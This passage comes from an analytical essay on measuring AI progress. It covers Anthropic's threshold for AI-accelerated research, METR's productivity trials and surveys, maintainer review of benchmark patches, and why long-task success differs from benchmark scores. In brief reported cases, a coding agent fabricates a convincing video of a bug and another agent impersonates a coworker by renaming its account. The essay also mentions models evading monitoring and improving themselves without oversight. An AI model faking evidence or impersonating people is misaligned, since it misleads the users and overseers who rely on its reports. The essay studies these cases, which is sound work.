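The choice of the earlier rate matters more. METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had sustained 18 points a year for part of that time, the ratio would be only 1.6. If AI was already speeding up the research in 2025, however, the rate without AI's help would have been lower than METR's average, and the ratio would be above 1.9.

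The second condition is that AI is plausibly the cause. Suppose that progress is twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic could then correctly say that its progress had doubled, but not that AI had doubled it.

The company's statements make those two comparisons easy to confuse. In the public version of its Risk Report in August 2026, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below twofold. Benzinga explains that the comparison was with the same research done without AI. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR used figures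 from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

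By early November, Anthropic had changed its position, saying in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra argued that same week that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

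By METR's figures, the first condition is about as likely to be met as not. The second requires only a plausible link to AI, and METR's 80% figure would satisfy it if roughly right. Anthropic either has passed its threshold or is so close to it that no current measurement could show which.

### A jump or a lasting change

Mythos Preview belongs to a family of larger models than the Opus models before it. A company that moves to larger models may make a large one-time gain and then return to its old pace. For a while, this looks much like a lasting increase in pace. In the invented example below, an index has been rising by 15 points a year. In one case it jumps by 14 points and then returns to that pace, and in the other it starts to rise by 29 points a year.

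| Months | One jump | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 154 | 157 |
| 6 | 171.5 | 164.5 |
| 9 | 175 | 172 |
| 12 | 179 | 179 |
| 15 | 183 | 186 |
| 18 | 186.5 | 193.5 |

After a year the two scores are equal, so an evaluator whose scores are uncertain by a few points would struggle to tell a lasting change from a single jump. Only scores from later models can settle it. Anthropic gave METR scores for some later models that it had not released, and these made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos and that the internal models rule it out. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure published with one of Anthropic's earlier models, to 1.9.

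dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a change of pace. If the jump came with the Mythos family, progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. If the change of pace began ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research, the figure was 1.69. METR's data rule out a jump with no change of pace, but they fit this mixture quite well. dprkay's own guess is that progress is now about twice as fast, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times.

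### Could it be reinforcement learning?

Another explanation is that the pace did change, but not because of AI assistance. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic merely made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning that had made OpenAI's scores rise faster in 2024. According to Epoch AI, METR's time horizon also began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were still too weak.

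Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025. The speedup is visible in the public index, without internal data. OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. If reasoning models had doubled the pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the leading companies would now be progressing four times as fast as before 2024.

This would also explain the estimate of 1.4 for all developers together, since OpenAI's change falls near the start of METR's earlier period and so raises the rate before October 2025. It would also mean that Anthropic had not met the second condition of its threshold, because a better training method does not count as AI automating research.

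METR only partly answers this. It accepts that causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025, when nostalgebraist's change occurs. It claims that AI had become the main reason for the faster pace by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted the grounds for this claim. One of the researchers METR quotes preferred a non-AI explanation, and Anthropic redacted that explanation too.

The loss curves provide a check that does not depend on the redacted evidence. The loss of Anthropic's base models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Reinforcement learning cannot lower a base model's loss, so something else was improving, although better data or human ideas could explain the faster fall.

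The two explanations also predict different trends from here. After OpenAI's change in 2024, its scores rose at a steady new rate. If Anthropic has merely made the same change, its AECI trend should now stay straight, whereas a growing contribution from AI should make it steeper. The unreleased model with a score of 186.3 is roughly on the existing trend. That fits a steady pace, but a few months is too short for much steepening to show.

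Hiring is a simpler possible explanation for the speed-up. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and according to dprkay, a second named it as one of the two biggest. Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) gives another reason, based on OpenAI, to doubt that AI is doubling the pace at Anthropic. OpenAI researchers' token use rose about tenfold between July and November 2026 and their lines of code increased sharply, but the number of experiments each researcher ran hardly grew. If AI were doubling the pace at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a very significant gain at OpenAI too. However, the number of experiments is a limited guide. Researchers who plan better may learn more from the same number, and OpenAI's loss did start to fall much faster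 in 2026.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

For AI to double the pace of progress, it has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra's argument has two steps. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If growth in compute stays the same, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Suppose that algorithms normally contribute a share s of progress. To double the total, they have to improve faster by a factor of:

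(2 − (1 − s)) / s = 1 + 1/s

To double the overall pace of AI progress without faster growth in computation, algorithmic progress must be 3 times as fast if algorithms contribute half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they contribute two-thirds. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling the pace with the same computation then takes nine times as much labour. Given uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, or about ten after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

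In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This agrees surprisingly well with Cotra's result, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's result depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds of discovery instead of half, tripling the pace would take only about five times as much labour (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2).

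Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic put the gain from Mythos at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely if it meant that AI helped as much as having staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

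A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for computers to run it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's result is evidence against the most extreme version of this compute bottleneck, in which extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. The result does not test the more moderate possibility that a shortage of compute will later cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

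### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure, the share of a company's AI research and development that is led by AI. It proposed that companies publish this figure, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's own AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

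Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind this estimate. An AI rater can review far more work than a person could, but it may give Claude too much credit, for instance because Claude writes most of the text the rater reads. The February figure was below 1%, which limits how large a constant error could be. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, that figure would have been at least 5%. A constant error of this kind therefore cannot explain a rise to 26%.

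But the bias could have grown between February and August. People may have clearly led most of the work in February, while by August much more of it may have been shared, with a person choosing the question and Claude designing and running the experiments. A rater that always credited Claude for shared work would make a small error in February and a large one in August. Anthropic could test for this by having researchers rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

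The percentage also depends on how much each piece of work counts. AI could therefore lead 26% of the work even though, as METR found, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers did tell METR that they saw early signs of such contributions.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. METR's experience suggests that the evaluators' main difficulty will be getting access. Bot Mutiny reports that halfway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

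### Limits tied to measured ability

Both companies have discussed using such measurements to limit how fast they develop AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In an article of 22 November, Pachocki proposed a way to do this. In Kaplan's summary, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

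On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman widened this into a proposal that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits change over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they suggested Pachocki's measure as the yardstick.

A limit on loss accounts for improvements in training methods, which gives it a clear advantage over the limits on training computation in earlier proposals. Companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same computation, so a limit on computation becomes looser every year. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss for this reason, and Cotra called it a natural basis for limits.

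Kaplan objects that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning and that developers can easily shift it. A limit on loss would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which oaoage reports Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. To apply a common limit such as 0.75, both companies would also have to agree on a test text that neither had trained on.

Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred tests of ability over loss, but had not named a specific alternative. Kaplan's article of 4 December proposes using several measures together, covering a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first could be an index like the AECI, which reflects reinforcement learning but needs a steady supply of new benchmarks. The third is most closely related to what Kaplan most wants to prevent, AI improving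 itself without human oversight. It is also the hardest to turn into a limit. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could not rule out a speed-up by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

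## Trials and surveys of people who use the models

METR had good reason to be wary of what Anthropic's staff said about their own speed, because it had already timed people's work and found that they can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Workers' estimates of the time a model saves them, their impressions of how capable it is, and their forecasts of how well later models will score can err in different directions. Where researchers have been able to check, people have often overestimated the time AI saved them and underestimated how fast models would improve.

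### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known check is a randomised trial from the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial included 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

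Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and took an average of two hours on each.

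Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, averaging 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine-learning specialists.

The slowdown is larger in the raw averages, at 34%. Judging by the developers' own predictions, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

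The developers' predicted times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to observe because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them.

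Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it did not help. They already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked information about many of their unwritten rules. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Several of these reasons would matter much less to someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, so the trial doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general, even in early 2025.

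### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
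| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest faster work, but neither rules out no effect. The +19% and −18% estimates are also not fully comparable, because six of the original developers did not return. Even with the same developers, the change would not measure progress in models alone, because many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which have different harnesses.

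METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 95 minutes each and the other three to 20. If the developer submits all ten to the trial, the measured saving will be 27.5%, but it will be only 5% if the developer holds back the three that AI shortens most.

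METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more of them unwilling to give up AI for half their tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates. Its winter summary, *Progress Report* (2026), goes further and says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The intervals in the table are too wide to establish this by themselves, and METR also bases its view on conversations with the participants. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate the effect of the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions chosen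 to favour AI, it estimated a speed-up of 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data as a whole.

A better trial will be hard to design. If METR gave everyone the same tasks, developers could not hold any back, but the work would be less like their own. Earlier experiments with artificial tasks found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, and Becker and colleagues used real tasks because they doubted that such results applied to ordinary work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more people might refuse to take part.

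### What people say about their own gains

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but their answers are much harder to check. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median answer to how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

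The increase in speed and the increase in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher has a 40-hour week. With AI, the researcher spends 20 hours on analysis that would have taken 40 without it, and 20 hours on charts that would have taken 80. The same work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher works three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as 10 hours of the old analysis, the week's work is 1.25 times as valuable as before.

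The median respondent to METR's survey put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times its value without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The estimated multiple therefore grew by about half in the first year, and respondents expected it to grow by only a quarter in the next.

People gave all three answers in early 2026, so the answers show how they remembered the previous year rather than what they would have said at the time. METR notes that the first figure is consistent with earlier surveys. However, in METR's first trial, around March 2025, a different group also believed that AI was helping them, but timing their work showed that it slowed them down.

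There are other reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may have overcorrected.

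Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments. Respondents' optimism may explain only part of the difference, because most of the experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the models were better.

Neither the trials nor the survey directly measures how much people think the models themselves have improved. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions every year, or have them compare an old model with a new one on their own work without knowing which was which. METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same participants. Arena's voters compare two models, but they judge single answers rather than weeks of work.

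People's informal impressions of models can differ considerably from what they say about their own speed. One of the 16 developers in the first trial, who works on the software behind the forum LessWrong, wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* a few months after taking part. The developer was struck by how much more capable models had become since February 2025, and found that newer ones such as Opus 4 and o3 could do far more with less guidance. The developer could accept having been slower with AI back then, but found it much harder to believe that the newer models would have the same effect. Both impressions could be right, because a model can improve a great deal before it saves an expert any time.

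### Code that passes tests but not review

Researchers can also ask experts whether they would accept a model's work. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to include. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI, without telling them who or what had written each one. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

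Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own projects' past decisions. To measure this, METR also asked them to review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower than their scores on SWE-bench's automatic tests. METR's figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests on average, while maintainers would have approved about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

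Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the code. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections.

The study therefore shows that test scores overstated how much of the models' work was ready to use. It is much less clear whether usefulness was also growing more slowly than the scores. The adjusted approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this difference was only weakly significant. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the approval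 rate rose faster than the test score.

Even a clear difference in points would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model's test score rises from 30% to 60% while the approval rate rises from 15% to 30%. The gap doubles from 15 points to 30, but the model succeeds twice as often by both measures.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the one-half figure should not be applied to the models of late 2026. More recent evidence comes from companies that use agents in their own research.

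### Tasks set by OpenAI's staff

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said its agents were handling more complex tasks and succeeding more often, and that many staff felt research was moving meaningfully faster.

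The newsletter The Rundown AI pointed out that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that OpenAI's charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It added that researchers each ran more experiments but also had more computing power, so agents may not have caused the increase.

OpenAI followed this on 18 November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which examined where agents still did badly. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

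An overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks staff delegate. If they gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If three-quarters of the tasks were checks on training runs, the rate would be about 65%, with no change in the model.

Naam's calculations indicate roughly how much worse OpenAI's models do on these tasks than on METR's original ones. They imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. Combining the 12-minute figure with the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours gives OpenAI's agents a 50% time horizon of roughly two hours.

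The same two figures give a slope (β) of about 0.6, close to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If this rough calculation is right, success falls with task length about as gradually on OpenAI's tasks as on METR's, but agents start from a much lower level. An agent that succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. This could be stronger evidence about pace than the gap itself, but it covers only a few months, and staff will probably hand over harder work as agents improve. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Giving each new model the same sample of staff tasks would separate the agents'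 improvement from changes in what people ask of them.

### Forecasts that were too low

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

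Some of these forecasts were about revenue rather than ability. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is some evidence that customers find the models useful, but it also depends on prices and on how many businesses have started buying them.

The forecasts all cover the same 18 months, so they are not independent tests of people's judgement. If progress was unusually fast in that period, most forecasters would have been too low for the same reason, and the same people could have looked too optimistic in a slower period. The machine-learning specialists in the 2025 trial greatly overestimated how much time AI would save experienced developers, while Todd found AI experts too cautious about progress. A programmer could easily make both mistakes, by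 believing that AI already saves an hour a day when it saves nothing and that next year's models will be only slightly better.

A careful prediction can go out of date within weeks. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. Seven weeks later, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still possible to measure the time horizon.

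By November, press accounts of METR's update put the best models' time horizon at about 40 hours. That is well above the January forecast, but less than half of what Cotra expected in March. Even at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach only about 52 hours by the end of December. METR's estimates for such long tasks are very uncertain, so the March forecast may prove more accurate than it now appears.

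## Why progress can seem faster than benchmark scores show

When users say that a model has improved far more than its benchmark scores suggest, the benchmarks may not measure some of the improvement, or the users may be overestimating it.

### Small gains on every step

Most benchmark questions are short, but many jobs require a long series of correct steps. If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of getting every step right in a 50-step job rises from about 8% to about 61%. A benchmark that tests single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points.

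Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express this as the length of job a model can do. If it gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing falls to s after about this many steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 14 steps. With 99% success per step, the job can be about 69 steps long, and with 99.9%, about 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Job length could therefore keep doubling while success per step rose by smaller and smaller amounts, and on short tests progress would appear to be slowing.

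The formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that a single mistake ruins the job. But agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. The table gives the chance of finishing the 50-step job if an agent repairs a fixed share of its mistakes.

| Share of mistakes repaired | 95% right per step | 99% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 61% |
| 30% | 17% | 70% |
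| 80% | 61% | 90% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five mistakes does as well as one that gets 99% right and repairs none. Better repair can therefore raise the success rate from 8% to 61% even if the model makes as many mistakes as before. But if the older model already repaired four out of five mistakes, and the new one does too, getting 99% of steps right instead of 95% raises the success rate only from 61% to 90%.

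In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate an agent's chance of completing a job when a mistake doesn't end it at once. The agent goes off course on 3% of steps, and each step it spends off course has a 5% chance of causing a failure it can't undo. If it can't get back on course, it has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of getting back on course at each step, its chance of getting through rises to about 60%.

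Real agents often fail to recover from mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe one that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Software engineering agents recovered more often because their environment gave them more feedback.

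Without hints, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued only 22% and 24% of their own failing runs in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026). All of these runs had already gone badly wrong, so the figures probably understate how often the models repair an ordinary mistake. *SecondChance* (2026) found that agents can finish a task without repairing the original error, which happened in 40 of 84 successful runs in one test environment.

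The assumption that the success rate stays constant from step to step also fails. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total, one word at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the small ones, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. Planting mistakes in a model's earlier answers made later mistakes more likely, except in reasoning models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that reasoning models can still do worse on longer tasks. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, mostly because the prompts contained longer lists. A success rate measured on a short test may therefore overestimate how well a model will do on a long task.

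Jobs of the same length also differ in difficulty. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a roughly constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. A model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours would then succeed on only 6% of 48-hour tasks, whereas the curve METR fits to a model like Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 30%. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded instead that the risk falls over the course of a task.

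Zhao shows that the data do not imply that the risk of failure falls during a task, either. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one half of the 12-hour tasks and 10% of the other half, for an average of 50%. If a 24-hour task is like two 12-hour tasks in a row, the success rates drop to 81% and 1%, for an average of 41%. That is well above the 25% that a single constant risk would predict, even though the risk does not fall during any task. A user whose work is like the easier half could rely on the model for long jobs well before the average suggests.

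Users who report a sudden improvement on long jobs can therefore be right even if scores on short tests have barely moved. All-or-nothing scoring is again the cause, but here the scoring rule comes from the user's own work.

### The point at which a tool becomes worth using

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) dates one such change to November 2025. With Claude Opus 4.5, Willison found for the first time that Claude Code usually got things right by default. Earlier models had needed correcting so often that using them was not clearly faster than working without them.

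An invented example shows how this can happen while a model improves steadily. A programmer can do a task by hand in 60 minutes. Describing it to an agent takes 5 minutes, and reviewing the result takes 20. If the review finds a mistake, the programmer does the task by hand. The programmer can also skip the review, but then any mistake takes 300 minutes to fix later.

| Agent's success rate | Average time with review | Average time without review | Best choice |
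|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73 minutes | 245 minutes | By hand, 60 minutes |
| 40% | 61 minutes | 185 minutes | By hand, 60 minutes |
| 60% | 49 minutes | 125 minutes | Agent with review, 49 minutes |
| 80% | 37 minutes | 65 minutes | Agent with review, 37 minutes |
| 95% | 28 minutes | 20 minutes | Agent without review, 20 minutes |
| 99% | 26 minutes | 8 minutes | Agent without review, 8 minutes |

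Doubling the agent's benchmark score from 20% to 40% saves the programmer nothing, because the agent only becomes worth using at about 42%. At about 92%, the programmer can reasonably trust its work without a review.

O'Bryant (2026) suggests in *2x, not 10x* that models have passed the most important threshold, being reliable enough to run in automated feedback loops, and that further gains will matter much less. In the table, this is true only for someone who keeps reviewing everything. Going from 80% to 99% saves that person 11 minutes a task, but saves 29 minutes for someone who can stop reviewing. O'Bryant still reworks the model's drafts heavily, because models can't reliably judge whether code will be easy to maintain.

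The threshold also depends on how easily the user can catch mistakes. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer danluu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex produced a convincing video of the bug, but the video came from an artificial set-up built to fake it. Codex's next answer was correct, and danluu still considered the exercise a huge time saver, though a user who had believed the video would have lost time.

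The programmers who noticed a change in late 2025 were probably right that the tools had become more useful to them, but that does not mean the models had begun to improve faster. METR's time horizon for Opus 4.5 was about one and a half times that of GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier, and this rate of improvement is no faster than the usual trend. Willison adds that many people tried the new tools over the December holidays, so some may have discovered in January what they could have found earlier.

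### Better harnesses, lower prices and faster answers

A benchmark that always uses the same harness can't measure improvements to the harness. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to pick the best of an agent's several attempts at a task. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, from 81.8% to 90.2% without changing the agent's model. It raised the rate on SWE-bench by only 2.4 points.

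*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which a system solved a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves without making an error. A model that got 99.9% of the moves right would have practically no chance of finishing. The harness collected at least three answers at every step and chose between them by vote. But few jobs divide so neatly into small steps, and voting helps only if the answers don't all contain the same mistake.

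Researchers and users disagree about how much harnesses contribute in practice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that finishing a long task increasingly depends on the harness rather than the model. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, argues that coding agents' abilities come mostly from the models and that the software around them is still bad. Lynch's coding agent split a new feature into ten subtasks that it could have done at the same time, but did them one after another. Rahman and colleagues found that an agent's chance of recovering from a mistake depended on the task and its feedback, not on the harness. The harnesses people use every day may add much less than the research systems show is possible.

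Lower prices can matter as much. If the price of an attempt falls by 90%, a user can buy ten attempts for the old price of one. Even on verifiable tasks, the extra attempts may help less than expected, because repeated runs usually give the same result. Zhao notes that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

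The benefit of a faster model is similarly limited. In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, danluu considered what would happen if a top model ran 10 to 100 times as fast, and found that searching files and compiling code would then become the bottleneck. If a job takes an hour and the model accounts for 50 minutes of it, a model ten times as fast would cut the total to 15 minutes, and one a hundred times as fast to 10.5 minutes.

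In all these cases, users are right that the product has improved, but the model itself has not become more capable. A developer who wants to know whether a training method worked needs to distinguish improvements in the model from improvements in the rest of the product.

### Tasks that no test covers

Users often discover a new ability before any benchmark tests for it, because benchmark designers have to think of the kind of task, collect examples and find a way to score them. When people began cracking unsolved historical ciphers with AI in September 2026, the usual benchmarks contained no such ciphers. Going from solving none to solving dozens would therefore not have raised a model's scores on those benchmarks.

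Large software projects are another example. In "We should be more ambitious with the software we build", danluu describes pgrust, Michael Malis's AI-built version of the database Postgres. Malis tested it so thoroughly that he uncovered bugs in Postgres itself. Danluu thinks projects like this would once have been too large to be feasible.

Here, people are often right that the model has a new ability, and the benchmark scores are incomplete. But as with the ciphers, the previous model might also have managed the task if anyone had tried it.

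### Attention to striking successes

Danluu also says that almost all such rewrites are bad, and would have assumed pgrust was bad too without knowing Malis. People mostly share the rare successes, and the number of successes grows with the number of attempts. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 produces something remarkable. If users make 100,000 attempts in September and a million in December, the number of remarkable results rises from about 10 to about 100, even if the model has not changed. A reader who hears only about the successes would think the model had become ten times better.

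That reader is wrong about the success rate but right about what is possible. Dan Luu argues that, for someone deciding whether to attempt an ambitious project, it doesn't matter that most other people's projects are bad.

A single impressive score can mislead in the same way. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, which helped create the impression that progress was accelerating. But METR's Joel Becker told Lee that a single task could have moved the estimate by about six hours.

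Striking failures spread just as easily and can make progress look slower than it is. A screenshot of a model miscounting the letters in a word gives little idea of how often the model makes that mistake.

### When scores outrun experience

Benchmark scores can also rise faster than a model's usefulness, even without contamination, if training mainly improves performance on the verifiable tasks that benchmarks contain. Suppose such tasks make up a quarter of an office's work. If training raises the model's success rate by 20 percentage points on these tasks and by 4 points on everything else, the benchmark score rises by 20 points, but the success rate across all the office's work rises by only 8.

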